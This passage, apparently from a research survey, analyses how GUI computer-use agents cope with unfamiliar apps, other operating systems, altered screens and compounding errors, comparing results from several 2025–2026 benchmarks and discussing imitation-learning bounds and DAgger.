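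The pattern does not hold in other apps. In the expense tracker Pro Expense, UI Voyager and Gemini each passed 93.3% of attempts on the inherited templates. On the new templates, UI Voyager passed 33.3% and Gemini 13.3%, so at least some of the new templates are much harder than the inherited ones.

The published figures are also inconsistent. The paper reports a score of 79.0% for Gemini on the new templates, but a plain average of the app-by-app results in its appendix gives 56% to 65%, depending on which of the two clock apps named as the original is used. By that average, Gemini loses 21 to 25 points when the templates change and UI Voyager loses 26 to 28, so most of the contrast between them disappears. The effect of changing the app is better supported, because the reported figures fall within the ranges calculated from the appendix. The average drop for the 13 agents is 10 to 15 points,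 against a reported 12.2, and Gemini's drop on the inherited templates is 24 to 30 points, against a reported 29.0.

Qwen3-VL-8B, a larger relative of the 4B model that UI Voyager was trained from, is a better comparison. In the summary table, UI Voyager beats it by 33 points on the inherited templates and by 2 on the new ones. In the app-by-app results, UI Voyager leads by 23 to 30 points on the inherited templates and by 6 to 12 on the new ones. In both sets of results, its lead is much larger on the kind of task it practised.

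This still doesn't prove tuning to the benchmark, because the two models differ in size as well as training, and the two groups of templates ask for different operations. Training an agent to add expenses should make it better at that task, which is a legitimate improvement. To measure the effect properly, researchers would need to test the 4B model before and after its training, on old and new templates of matched difficulty.

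### Whether the new apps are harder

A drop in success could also mean that the new apps are harder for anyone to use. Tran and colleagues checked that a person could complete every task, but some tasks could still be harder in the new apps. They give no human success rates or completion times for each app, and they acknowledge that the number of steps may differ. If saving a favourite takes three taps in one contacts app and eight in another, an agent has more chances to go wrong in the second, however well it knows the app.

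A few results look more like the effect of an obstacle in the software than of a lack of practice. In the music player SicMu Neo, all 13 agents, from the smallest to Gemini, scored 20% on the five inherited templates. Agents of such different ability are unlikely to tie by chance, so they probably all passed the same task and failed the other four. Human annotators also suspected a fault in the app, the emulator, the network or the verifier in 62 of the 559 failures they labelled.

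Agents did better on the inherited calendar templates in Fossify Calendar (44.3%) than in the original calendar app (36.3%), which suggests that AndroidWorld's apps aren't simply easier. Gemini may have seen some of the "new" apps during training, in which case the comparison understates the effect of unfamiliar software.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by training one agent only on the original apps and another only on the new ones. If each agent did better on the apps it was trained on, difficulty could not explain both results. Until someone runs this experiment, AnyAppBench supports only the conclusion that success in one app is a poor guide to success in another app that does the same job, and that some unknown part of the average drop comes from the agents being unfamiliar with the new apps.

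### Six platforms

Moving to another operating system changes more than moving to another app, because the windows, menus, gestures and keyboard shortcuts may all be different. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on Linux, Windows, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with 48 tasks for each. Another 12 tasks involve a desktop and a phone together. Agents saw only screenshots. The table gives success rates for people and the three strongest models, and the number of tasks that use applications built for the benchmark.

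| Platform | People | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | Tasks with custom-built apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6% | 89.6% | 85.4% | 95.8% | 2 of 48 |
| Windows | 78.4% | 66.7% | 62.5% | 58.3% | 33 of 48 |
| macOS | 79.8% | 50.0% | 54.2% | 39.6% | 27 of 48 |
| iOS | 75.2% | 33.3% | 41.7% | 18.8% | 27 of 48 |
| Android | 72.6% | 77.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% | 43 of 48 |
| Web | 76.9% | 87.5% | 70.8% | 81.3% | 48 of 48 |

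People's scores vary little, from 72.6% on Android to 83.3% on the tasks that combine two devices. Gemini 4 Argon solves 95.8% of the Linux tasks but only 18.8% of the iOS tasks. All three frontier models beat people on Linux but trail them by more than 25 points on both iOS and macOS. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 has an even larger relative drop, from 68.8% on Linux to 6.3% on Windows. But Qwen 3.8 Max does worse on Linux (6.3%) than on Android (31.3%).

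With 48 tasks per platform, each task accounts for about two percentage points of the success rate. The usual 95% confidence interval for Gemini runs from about 86% to 99% on Linux and from about 10% to 32% on iOS, so chance in the choice of tasks cannot explain that difference. Chance could easily explain smaller differences, because the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 10 points.

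The tasks differ between platforms. Annotators estimated how many steps a person would need for each task and revised the outliers, but people still averaged 46 steps on Android and 89 on macOS. The macOS tasks were nevertheless the quickest on the five platforms that Shen and colleagues timed, averaging 165 seconds, compared with 207 to 213 seconds on the others. Since human success rates were also steady across platforms, the iOS and macOS tasks are unlikely to be much harder for people. They could still be harder for agents for reasons unrelated to familiarity with the platform.

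Platform conventions are one likely reason. In a desktop calendar, an agent can often click on a time field and type "18:00". An iPhone may instead show a picker wheel, with columns that spin to set the hour and minute. The agent has to swipe about the right distance, check where the wheel stopped and correct any overshoot, perhaps several times for each column. The on-screen keyboard may then cover the button it needs next, and it may have to close a sheet that slides up over the app before it can use anything behind it. The goal is still the same, and people who own phones hardly notice these extra steps.

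The harness also changes with the platform. On desktops, an agent writes a short Python script at each step, which can click on a cell, type a formula and press Enter. On Android it can send several commands at once, but on iOS it must return exactly one action per step, in a different format. Agents see only their three most recent steps, which may cover a dozen actions on a desktop but only three on iOS, so an agent on iOS may lose access to its earlier work sooner. The instructions also forbid terminal windows on Windows but do not mention them on Linux or macOS.

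These differences may account for part of the gap on iOS, but they cannot explain why Gemini drops from 95.8% on Linux to 39.6% on macOS, where the action format and rules are nearly identical. Both sets of tasks also use many of the same programs, including LibreOffice, GIMP and Thunderbird, though over half of the macOS tasks use custom-built apps and almost none of the Linux tasks do. Developers have had OSWorld's Linux desktop to practise on since 2024, and this practice has probably helped on Linux.

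Another iOS benchmark shows how much the interface between model and phone can matter. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps and 133 tasks, and tested an earlier generation of models with and without help. The help was the accessibility tree and, in most cases, extra actions such as opening an app by name or tapping a control by its identifier. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 26.3% of tasks from screenshots alone and 51.9% with the help.

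In one task, Opus had to order food and then post a message in another app. Working from screenshots, it reached the checkout and spent the rest of its 50 steps trying to switch on a small payment-confirmation control. With the extra information, it finished the whole task in 22 steps. GPT-5.4 Mini did worse with the extra information, falling from 26.3% to 15.8%. For the stronger models, though, a good part of the shortfall on iOS depends on how they see and operate the phone, and may have little to do with whether they understand the apps.

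### Applications built for the test

Shen and colleagues built 18 applications, including a shop, a bank, a ride-hailing service and an email client, mainly to keep accounts, payments and other data under their own control. The applications are also a useful test of memorisation because they did not exist when the agents were trained. Agents that succeeded only by memorising particular programs should be unable to use them.

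All 48 web tasks use custom-built apps, and the three frontier models solved between 70.8% and 87.5% of them. On Android, 43 of the 48 tasks use custom-built apps, and the other five use ordinary ones. Shen and colleagues do not report success on the 43 tasks separately, but the totals imply a minimum. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 39 Android tasks, so even if it solved all five in ordinary apps, it solved at least 34 of the 43, or 79%. The minimum is 74% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Gemini 4 Argon.

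This is strong evidence against pure memorisation of applications. Jang and colleagues found something similar with apps they built for their study. From screenshots alone, the five commercial models passed 63% to 78% of the single-app tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 93% when it also had the accessibility tree and the extra actions. There were only 27 single-app tasks, and a language model graded them. On tasks that span several apps, no model passed more than 37%, even with the accessibility tree and extra actions. The apps were all equally new, so the length and complexity of the task mattered a great deal.

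However, the custom-built apps are new only in a limited sense, because both teams modelled theirs on familiar services, with tabs, search boxes, shopping carts and checkout pages in the usual places. An agent that has practised in many online shops may be able to use a new one with a similar layout but not one that breaks the usual conventions.

More surprisingly, the same arithmetic shows that all three models had lower success rates in custom-built apps on iOS than on Android. Claude solved 20 of the 48 iOS tasks, so it solved at most 20 of the 27 that use custom-built apps, or 74%. The maximum is 59% for GPT-6 Astra and 33% for Gemini. Each model's maximum on iOS is below its lowest possible rate on Android. Most of these apps have both Android and iOS versions, and neither version can have been familiar to the agents.

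New applications therefore cannot fully explain the poor results on iOS. The platform, the harness or the particular tasks must also contribute. The difference is at least 29 points for Gemini but could be as small as 5 for Claude, and the different mix of tasks might well explain a difference of 5 points.

Agents can also sometimes operate a platform without its native controls. In the 12 two-device tasks, a phone appears in a window on a Linux or Windows desktop, and the agent operates it with a mouse and keyboard. Claude solved 10 of the 12, the same rate as people. So its trouble on iOS does not extend to every phone interface, although these phones run Android and 12 tasks is a very small sample.

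### Lower scores on other benchmarks

Researchers often cite a lower score on a second benchmark as evidence that agents generalise badly. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about desktop agents. Its benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 applications, most of them in a graphical interface that the agent sees through screenshots. The table compares success on these tasks with previously published scores on OSWorld-Verified.

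| Agent | OSWorld-Verified, as published | OpenComputer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 75.0% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 73.1% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 56.2% | 32.3% |
| GUI-OWL-1.5-8B | 52.3% | 5.7% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 46.1% | 10.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 41.8% | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's score falls by about 7 points and GUI-OWL-1.5-8B's by about 47. The tasks changed along with the software, so these drops don't establish that GPT-5.4 has learned to use computers in general while GUI-OWL has learned only OSWorld. Wei and colleagues generated the new tasks with a language model, favoured workflows in the upper half of their difficulty scale, and rejected those that were short or followed a simple sequence. A task has 6.9 checks on average, and the agent must pass all of them.

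Harder tasks of this kind can widen the gap between two agents' scores even if neither has trouble with new software. Suppose one agent meets each requirement of a task with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.75, independently of the other requirements. They succeed on 90% and 56% of tasks with two requirements, but on 70% and 13% of tasks with seven, although neither agent's skill at each requirement has changed.

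Changes in ranking are more informative, because extra difficulty alone would not normally reverse the order of two agents. In published OSWorld-Verified results, GUI-OWL is 4 points behind Qwen 3.5 27B and more than 10 points ahead of Qwen 3.5 9B. On OpenComputer, it is 27 points behind the 27B model and also scores below the 9B model. This suggests that some of GUI-OWL's skill was specific to OSWorld, or at least that its OSWorld score overstated its general ability.

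The harness could also produce this pattern, because the OSWorld-Verified scores come from published reports, while Wei and colleagues ran OpenComputer themselves. *AndroidFlux* (2026) shows how much scores on the same phone tasks can differ. Qwen3.8-27B has a published score of 81.9% on AndroidWorld's 116 tasks but passed 54.3% of them when the researchers ran it in a Docker container, a packaged software environment. Another Qwen model passed 48.3% in an ordinary emulator and 23.3% in Docker. A comparison between one team's published score and another team's measurement could therefore show a drop of more than 25 points even if the apps were the same.

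Comparisons between AndroidWorld and MobileWorld have the same problem. When *MobileWorld* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced its benchmark, the best systems scored above 90% on AndroidWorld. On MobileWorld, the best framework scored 51.7% and the best single model 20.9%. MobileWorld uses different apps, but its tasks also take nearly twice as many steps (27.8 against 14.3 on average), and 62.2% of them involve more than one app, against 9.5% in AndroidWorld. About a fifth require the agent to ask the user for missing information, and another fifth involve external tools. Most of the single models tested scored below 10% on the tasks that require asking the user and close to zero on those that involve external tools.

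Later models' scores drop by very different amounts from AndroidWorld to MobileWorld. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) lists GUI-Owl-1.5-32B at 69.8% on AndroidWorld and 43.9% on MobileWorld, and Qwen3-VL-235B at 63.7% and 12.8%. The gap between the two models is about 6 points on AndroidWorld and 31 on MobileWorld. Familiarity with the apps may be one reason, but so may skill at long tasks, asking questions or using tools.

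*HyMobileAgent* (2026) reports that the agent UI-Venus 1.5 A3B scores 77.6% on AndroidWorld but only 9.7% on a set of tasks on physical phones with Chinese software. Seed 2.0 Pro scores 6 points lower than UI-Venus on AndroidWorld but reaches 44.7% on the physical phones. This reversal shows that AndroidWorld scores are a poor guide to performance on those phones. It doesn't show why, because the language, apps, devices and tasks all changed together.

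A low score on a new benchmark can also hide real transfer. In *What Memory Do GUI Agents Really Need?*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B model to keep a running record of which parts of a task it had finished. Training raised the model's score from 47.6% to 76.6% on AndroidWorld, and from 9.4% to 23.3% on MobileWorld, whose environments were not used in training. Its success rate on MobileWorld more than doubled, even though the gap between its two scores grew from 38 to 53 points.

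## Changes to the screen within familiar software

An agent can also meet an unfamiliar screen in a program it has practised on extensively. The user may have zoomed out, switched to a dark theme, left another window in front or filled the app with different messages. Because the program and the goal stay the same, a drop in success after one of these changes is better evidence that the agent has trouble reading and operating the screen than a drop after a change of app or platform.

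### From a screenshot to a click

On OSWorld, the harness normally takes a screenshot of 1920 × 1080 pixels. The model turns small patches of the image into lists of numbers, combines them with the instruction and the history, and writes a command such as click(960, 540). The harness then moves the pointer to the point 960 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top, and clicks. The command identifies its target only by position, so if a button has moved since the screenshot, the click lands on whatever is now in its place.

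Some web and phone agents choose a control instead of a point on the screen. Their harness makes a numbered list of buttons, links and fields from the structured description behind the page or app, which for a web page is the document object model (DOM). The model picks a number, and the harness clicks that element.

A new theme changes the colours and shapes a model uses to recognise a control, but it doesn't change the numbered list. A change of resolution or zoom alters the size and position of everything. It can also cause errors in converting coordinates, because some harnesses shrink the screenshot before sending it to the model. If the model picks (640, 360) on a copy 1280 pixels wide, the harness has to multiply both numbers by 1.5 for a screen 1920 pixels wide. If the harness uses the wrong factor, most clicks miss, however well the model reads the image.

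If a "Save" button is renamed "Done", the agent has to realise that it still does the same thing. Minimising a window takes all its controls off the screen, so the agent has to work out that the program is still running and reopen the window before it can do anything else.

### Finding a control and knowing how it works

In a grounding error, such as missing the PM button, the agent fails to find a control. An agent that taps a picker wheel and then tries to type into it has found the control but doesn't know how it works. A redesign can cause either failure. *TimeWarp* (2026), which rebuilds the same websites in successive versions, includes a news site whose search box becomes an icon. The agent has to recognise the icon and learn to click it before typing.

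In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested only the first ability. They gave a model one screenshot and one instruction, such as "Click on the Submit button", and checked whether the point it chose lay on the right control. They took 390 such steps from saved web pages and displayed each page in its original form, at 70% zoom, with smaller text, and in a new style with the buttons in a different order. They tested three related models, each with seven billion parameters.

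When the instruction named the control, zooming out lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. The new style lowered it by 1 to 3 points, and smaller text changed it by less than one point. The new style changed the outcome of 9–11% of the steps, but some hits became misses and some misses became hits, so the changes partly cancelled out in the average. Randomness in the models' output may account for some of these changes.

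The wording of the instruction mattered far more. Accuracy fell by 27 to 56 points when the instruction described the target by its position, as in "click the button above 'Email'". UI-TARS-1.5 found 91% of controls when the instruction named them and 35% when it located them by a neighbour. In everyday use, an agent writes its own description of the next target and can usually name it, but it may have to rely on position if the target is an unlabelled icon or one of five identical "Delete" buttons.

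A small drop in click accuracy can cause a large drop in task success. The zoomed-out page lowered UI-TARS-1.5's accuracy on named controls from about 91% to 85%. On a task that required ten such clicks, its success rate would fall from 39% to 19%, assuming that errors are independent and the model cannot retry a missed click.

### Everyday disturbances on the desktop

In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far success rates fell on whole tasks. They added nine disturbances, one at a time, to each of OSWorld's 369 tasks, making 3,321 tasks in all. The table shows the success rates of UI-TARS-1.5-7B, the best of the nine models they tested, and of two larger models.

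| Disturbance | UI-TARS-1.5-7B | UI-TARS-72B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 22.4% | 11.0% |
| Pop-up windows | 10.3% | 15.5% | 1.9% |
| Changed resolution | 11.7% | 14.3% | 6.4% |
| Stray marks on the screen | 23.3% | 20.4% | 9.5% |
| Subtitles over the screen | 22.8% | 19.3% | 10.3% |
| Overlapping windows | 19.3% | 18.9% | 5.8% |
| Accidental click | 22.5% | 14.4% | 7.5% |
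| Minimised application | 20.8% | 15.2% | 8.3% |
| Lost network connection | 22.0% | 19.8% | 7.5% |
| Login request | 10.5% | 9.4% | 6.6% |

Pop-ups and changed resolution each cut UI-TARS-1.5-7B's success rate by more than half. Marks and subtitles lowered it by less than two points, which could be due to chance with 369 tasks. The effects also differ between models. An accidental click hardly affected UI-TARS-1.5-7B but lowered the 72B model's success rate by 8 points.

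In recorded attempts, UI-TARS-1.5-7B clicked on a pop-up that did not cover the button needed for the task, and clicked beside its target after the screen resolution changed. In both cases, it failed to find or stay with the right control. After an accidental click or a minimised window, it sometimes treated the change as a result of its own last action, which is closer to acting without checking the current state.

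Further training helped much more with pop-ups than with a changed screen resolution, the two most damaging visual changes. Sun and colleagues trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on 128 tasks from their benchmark and added a second model to watch for unexpected changes. Success with pop-ups rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, while success at a changed resolution rose only from 11.7% to 12.5%. The agent evidently learned to ignore or close pop-ups, at least on a benchmark it had partly practised on, but not to aim its clicks correctly on a rescaled screen.

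All of these models are far weaker than current ones, and the harness allowed them only 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both limits). The results are therefore more useful for identifying which disturbances matter than for estimating how much performance a 2026 frontier agent would lose. For comparison, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues' cosmetic changes to OSWorld lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's single-run success rate by less than 3 points.

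### Coordinates and page structure

*RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that agents given the page's structure as well as the screen did not generally cope better with clutter, even though a blurred or recoloured button is still in the DOM. The study tested five agents on 172 web tasks and two others on 35 phone tasks, with and without disturbances of 42 types. Six of the seven agents used GPT-5.5, and the other, Claude Computer Use, used Claude Opus 4.8. A task counted as solved if the agent completed it in at least one of three attempts of up to ten steps.

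Every agent solved fewer tasks in the disturbed versions. The strongest, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, and the web agent WebVoyager fell from 31.3% to 17.9%. The next table covers only visual disturbances, such as cookie banners, small fonts and embedded frames. It shows losses relative to the undisturbed score, so a fall from 80% to 60% would be a 25% loss.

| Agent | How it selects a target | Loss under visual disturbance |
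|---|---|---|
| OpenManus | Browser tools, no screenshot | 6.2% |
| Claude Computer Use | Coordinates | 6.6% |
| Self-Operating Computer | Coordinates | 10.1% |
| Mobile-Agent-E (phone) | Coordinates | 12.5% |
| WebVoyager | Listed element | 20.0% |
| Browser-Use | Listed element | 41.4% |
| AppAgent (phone) | Listed element | 62.5% |

The three agents that click by coordinates lost 6.6% to 12.5%, and the three that choose from a list of elements lost 20% to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that choosing from a list adds a step that can fail, because the agent must first identify the right element. The list must also match what is on the screen. If a cookie banner covers a search button, the button may still be in the DOM, so the agent can select the right button but click the banner instead. An agent that works from a picture of the screen has a better chance of noticing and closing the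 banner.

Adding a screenshot does not necessarily solve this problem. Browser-Use had both the DOM and a screenshot, and still lost 41.4%. Mobile-Agent-E also received extra structure, as recognised text and icons, but used it to choose coordinates and lost far less. OpenManus had no screenshot and lost the least.

Wu and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because the agents also differ in how they plan, retry and track their progress. The phone results are especially uncertain. Losses of 12.5% and 62.5% are exactly one eighth and five eighths, and the design of the phone tests suggests that each loss was calculated from only eight tasks.

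Visual disturbance caused the smallest average loss overall, at 16.0%. The average loss was 23.1% for controls that responded in unusual ways, such as menus that open only when the pointer hovers over them, 26.7% for misleading or ambiguous content, and 35.3% for delays and interruptions. For these fairly recent models, finding a control on an altered screen seems to be a smaller problem than dealing with what the interface does next.

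### The same app with another user's content

Two people's copies of a messaging app have the same buttons but different chats. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) studied how such differences affect phone agents. They filled ten apps with content for ten invented users, keeping each app's structure fixed, and gave six small open-weight agents 1,200 tasks. Some tasks had the same target and wording for every user, while others asked for something from the user's own content.

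The agents completed 50.0% of the tasks on average. Their combined success rate ranged from 43.8% for one user to 53.1% for another. For shared targets, the highest and lowest success rates among users differed by 6.9 points, or 25 successes out of 360 attempts per user. Chance could produce a gap of about that size among ten users. The gap was 13.6 points for personal targets, but those targets differed between users.

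Park and colleagues also divided each task into sub-goals. The agents completed about 80% of the sub-goals on screens that look the same for everyone and 68% on screens with user-specific content. Every agent did worse on the user-specific screens, by 7 to 15 percentage points. The comparison probably overstates the effect of personal content, because the sub-goals also differ in difficulty. For example, tapping a fixed tab is easier than picking one post from a list of twenty, regardless of whose phone it is.

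The agents could open items but had trouble choosing which one to open. Asked for a particular post, an agent opened one with a similar title instead of scrolling until the right one appeared. In another case, the agent chose the wrong video from a list even though the right one was already visible. Both instructions gave the exact name of the target.

Training on recordings raised an 8B model's sub-goal success by 17.7 points on the shared screens but by only 4.2 points on the user-specific ones. Reinforcement learning that compared the same task across different users then added 5.9 points on the user-specific screens. The model had seen the apps before, but not the test users. A model can therefore learn part of the skill of handling user-specific screens without any change to the interface.

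Data from real phones show a similar pattern. In recordings from 83 people using 102 apps, the six agents scored about 5 points lower on stretches with user-specific labels. The tasks and apps also varied, so this difference alone is weak evidence that the labels lowered the scores.

### Sliders, date pickers and dropdowns

Researchers can also keep the agent the same and change the interface. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with UI-Verse, a set of test environments built around a small word processor with 63 functions. In the original design, some buttons show their names only when the pointer hovers over them, and rotating an image requires dragging it. The revised design has larger buttons with permanent labels, explicit controls for rotation and position, and more consistent sidebars. It also provides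 a shortcut back to the previous state and written procedures that the agent can follow.

With all the changes, success rose from 13% to 59% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 12% to 54% for OpenCUA-7B, and from 21% to 61% for Agent S3 with GPT-5.4 Mini as its planner. A language model sorted Agent S3's failures by main cause. The percentages below are shares of all attempts.

| Outcome for Agent S3 | Original design | Revised design |
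|---|---|---|
| Success | 21% | 61% |
| Failure of perception (misread the screen) | 8% | 5% |
| Failure of grounding (acted in the wrong place) | 43% | 20% |
| Failure of reasoning (chose the wrong step) | 28% | 14% |

Human annotators who checked the sorting blamed grounding somewhat less often than the language model did, but they found the same pattern of change.

For all three agents, the new design removed about half of the failures. The researchers wrote tasks that depend on the parts they had changed, so this result is not a general estimate of how much interfaces contribute to failures. The written procedures gave the agents knowledge as well as a clearer screen. A stronger model might have avoided many of the same failures with the original design.

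One of the partial redesigns more clearly separates failures to find a control from failures to know what to do. When Liu and colleagues changed the screen only by making buttons and states easier to see, Agent S3's grounding failures fell from 42% of attempts to 12%, but its reasoning failures rose from 25% to 37%. Some attempts that would have failed at a missed button now continued until the agent did not know what to do next.

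The most detailed evidence on individual controls comes from *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026), which introduces the Affora design system. Gao built 60 web components in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries, keeping the task the same. A mid-tier model, GPT-5.6 Luna or Terra, succeeded on 91% of attempts in plain HTML and on 68% to 87% in the libraries. The table shows four of the components, with three attempts at each version.

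| Control | Plain HTML | Eight libraries combined |
|---|---|---|
| Dropdown | 3 of 3 | 20 of 24 |
| Date picker | 3 of 3 | 20 of 24 |
| Expandable tree | 3 of 3 | 10 of 24 |
| Slider | 1 of 3 | 2 of 24 |

The four failures with date pickers all came from two libraries, Mantine and MUI, so how a developer builds the control evidently matters. A plain HTML dropdown has all its options in the page's structure from the start, whereas a library may add them only after a click. An agent that works from the structure then has to open the menu to learn the choices. But the agents usually failed with sliders even in plain HTML, which suggests a general difficulty in operating sliders, or a limit of the harness, more than a fault in any one library.

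Gao then repaired faulty components in two stages. Correcting the roles and names of controls in the page's structure raised success from 43% to 67%, and making the available choices and current state explicit raised it to 90%. The repairs therefore removed 47 of the 57 percentage points of failure on these components. Changing only the appearance had little effect. Across sixteen visual themes, success was 99.5% for agents that read the structure and 92% for those that used screenshots, against 94% with the plain controls. However, the screenshots had the possible targets marked on them, so this test is weak evidence of how well agents can find an unmarked button in a new theme.

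In a separate comparison, Gao left the interface unchanged and gave the agent a text file of instructions. Success rose from 46 of 60 attempts to all 60, the same result as with the redesigned interface. The agent could operate the original controls once it had the missing information, so it makes little sense to blame the failures on the model or the interface alone.

Redesigns also remove a much larger share of failures in some applications than in others. In one administrative application, success on tasks whose targets were hidden behind uninformative labels rose from 23% to 64% after a redesign, while success on tasks whose targets were already visible fell from 93% to 90%. In a customer-management program, overall success barely changed, from 72% to 71%. In an online shop built on Magento, the agents completed only 15% of the tasks with the original interface. Introducing a fault lowered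 this to 7%, and repairing it brought success back to 16%, so most failures there had some other cause. None of these tests used frontier models.

### Whether people would struggle too

Some of these changes would also slow down a person, who would have to close a pop-up, squint at small text or look for a button that has moved. Two of the disturbances in *AgentHijack* can make a task impossible for people too, because they cut the network connection or require a password that the agent doesn't have. Without those two, UI-TARS-1.5-7B's average success rate under disturbance is 18.7%, still below its normal 24.2%.

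The pop-ups may not be entirely fair either. One example in the paper has text about clicking at a pair of screen coordinates. A person would probably ignore this as nonsense, but an agent could take it for an instruction. Sun and colleagues give no human results for any of the nine disturbances.

In a pilot study by Wu and colleagues, people attempted a sample of the disturbed web and phone tasks and completed all of them within the agents' ten-step limit. The best web agent solved 71.4% of the disturbed web tasks, even with three attempts at each. The two rates are not directly comparable because people attempted only a sample, but at least those tasks were still manageable for people despite the disturbances.

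For UI-Verse, four researchers compared screenshots of the two designs and mostly rated them equally usable. They did not do timed runs of the tasks, so the redesign may have helped people too. Gao tested no people, and Park and colleagues report no human success rates. A person using a stranger's phone might also sometimes open the wrong chat.

Delays and failures also affect success rates very differently. Closing a pop-up takes a person a second or two, but it uses one of an agent's ten allowed steps. To find out how much of the agents' drop in success comes from such extra steps, researchers would have to give people and agents the same altered screens, count the additional steps each needs, and raise the agents' limit accordingly. The single-control variants in WebPageBench would suit this test.

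## How small errors take an agent outside its training data

An altered screen may cause only one wrong click. The agent may still complete the task if it recovers, but an agent trained on recordings of successful work has seen few of the screens that follow a mistake.

### One wrong click in a save dialog

Suppose a user asks an agent to save an open document as "budget" in the folder Projects. The agent opens the Save As dialog and types the name. It should open Projects, but it clicks one row too low and opens Photos.

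The people who made the recordings almost always opened the right folder. The training data therefore contains many screens with a name typed in and a folder open, and on nearly all of them the recorded action is to click Save. The new screen differs from those only in the word "Photos" at the top. The agent should go up a level and open Projects, but the recordings contain few examples of that, so it clicks Save.

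The dialog closes and the title bar shows "budget", as it would after a correct save. The agent declares success, but the verifier doesn't find the file in Projects. If the user also wanted the file attached to an email, the agent would look for it several steps later, in another program, and not see it in the list of files. It might then attach last month's version instead.

### How far one mistake can spread

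*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on how much these errors can hurt performance. Let e be how often the agent picks a different action from the expert in situations that the expert reaches, and let T be the number of steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1. The agent's expected total penalty can then exceed the expert's by as much as T²e.

The agent has T chances to make its first mistake while following the expert's path, so the probability of at least one mistake is at most Te. After that, it may reach screens that its training never covered, where e doesn't predict its behaviour. In the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every step, for a total of at most T. Multiplying this total by the probability of a mistake limits the expected loss to T × Te = T²e. With an error rate of 2%, the limit is 4.5 for a 15-step task and 18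 for a 30-step task, so doubling the length quadruples it. Some problems do show this quadratic growth, as Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) note in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, but in many others the loss grows more slowly.

Most benchmarks count a failed task once, however many of its T steps went wrong. The maximum penalty is then 1 instead of T, and the same argument limits the extra failure rate to Te, where e is the error rate per step. For 15 steps at a 2% error rate, that limit is 30%. The larger limit, T²e, matters when damage accumulates, for example when an agent in the wrong folder overwrites one file after another.

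### From steps to tasks

If every step succeeds with probability p and any error fails the task, a task of T steps succeeds with probability p to the power T, so small error rates add up over a long task.

| Success per step | 6 steps | 15 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 89% | 74% | 36% |
| 95% | 74% | 46% | 8% |

An agent that drops from 98% to 95% per step in unfamiliar software loses about 28 percentage points on a 15-step task.

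The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every step is equally risky and that the agent never recovers. Real agents violate all three assumptions. For example, an agent that cannot operate a date picker may fail at it five times in a row and do everything else correctly. At a 95% success rate per step, a 15-step task contains 0.75 wrong steps on average. If wrong steps come in clusters of five, only 15% of tasks contain any error, but the formula predicts that 54% will fail.

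Repairing half of its errors helps an agent as much as making half as many, leaving aside the extra steps that repairs take. Either way, its effective success rate is 97.5% per step, and it completes 68% of 15-step tasks. But the formula does not account for the possibility that an agent may become more likely to make another error once it has strayed onto unfamiliar screens.

### Corrections on the agent's own screens

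Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a method called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) for teaching agents to recover from errors. An agent first trains on ordinary demonstrations and then attempts the task. An expert labels each state the agent reaches with the action they would take there. A new agent trains on the original data plus these labels, and the cycle repeats. If the agent opens Photos by mistake, the expert labels that state "go up a level", and the next agent has an example of what to do there.

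With this method, e is instead the agent's error rate on the states it reaches itself. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost is then at most uTe. Ross and colleagues show that, after enough rounds of training, DAgger can find an agent that meets this bound up to an added constant.

If u stays small as tasks get longer, the cost grows in proportion to T instead of T². This requires an expert to be able to recover within a few steps. Leaving the wrong folder takes a click or two, so u is small. If the agent has overwritten the only copy of a file that every later step needs, even an expert cannot repair the damage, so u can be as large as T and the cost can again grow in proportion to T². The agent must also be able to imitate the expert on this wider range of screens, or e will remain high.

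### Tasks that start from an unusual state

If agents depend on familiar sequences of screens, they should do worse when a task starts partway through or from an odd state. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *WorldGUI*. They made 500 variants of 111 tasks in ten Windows and web applications by running a short script before the agent began. The script might complete some of the steps, open an unrelated tab or leave a menu open. An agent that follows its usual plan may click the open menu and close it.

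The table gives totals calculated from the published results for each type of software.

| | Usual starting state | Altered starting state |
|---|---|---|
| People | 91.9% | 83.8% |
| WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-5.1 | 67.6% | 41.0% |
| Agent S2 | 45.0% | 31.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39.6% | 20.0% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 23.4% | 9.8% |

People lost 8 points, so the variants are somewhat harder for anyone. The agents in the table lost 13 to 27 points. All of them are well behind current models, so their losses are weak evidence of how much a frontier agent would lose today.

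Some variants need extra steps, which could explain part of the drop. In others, the script had already done part of the work, yet the GPT-5.1 agent succeeded only 52.1% of the time. If length were all that mattered, its success rate should have risen on these variants. The comparison is not exact, because they may come from a harder mix of tasks.

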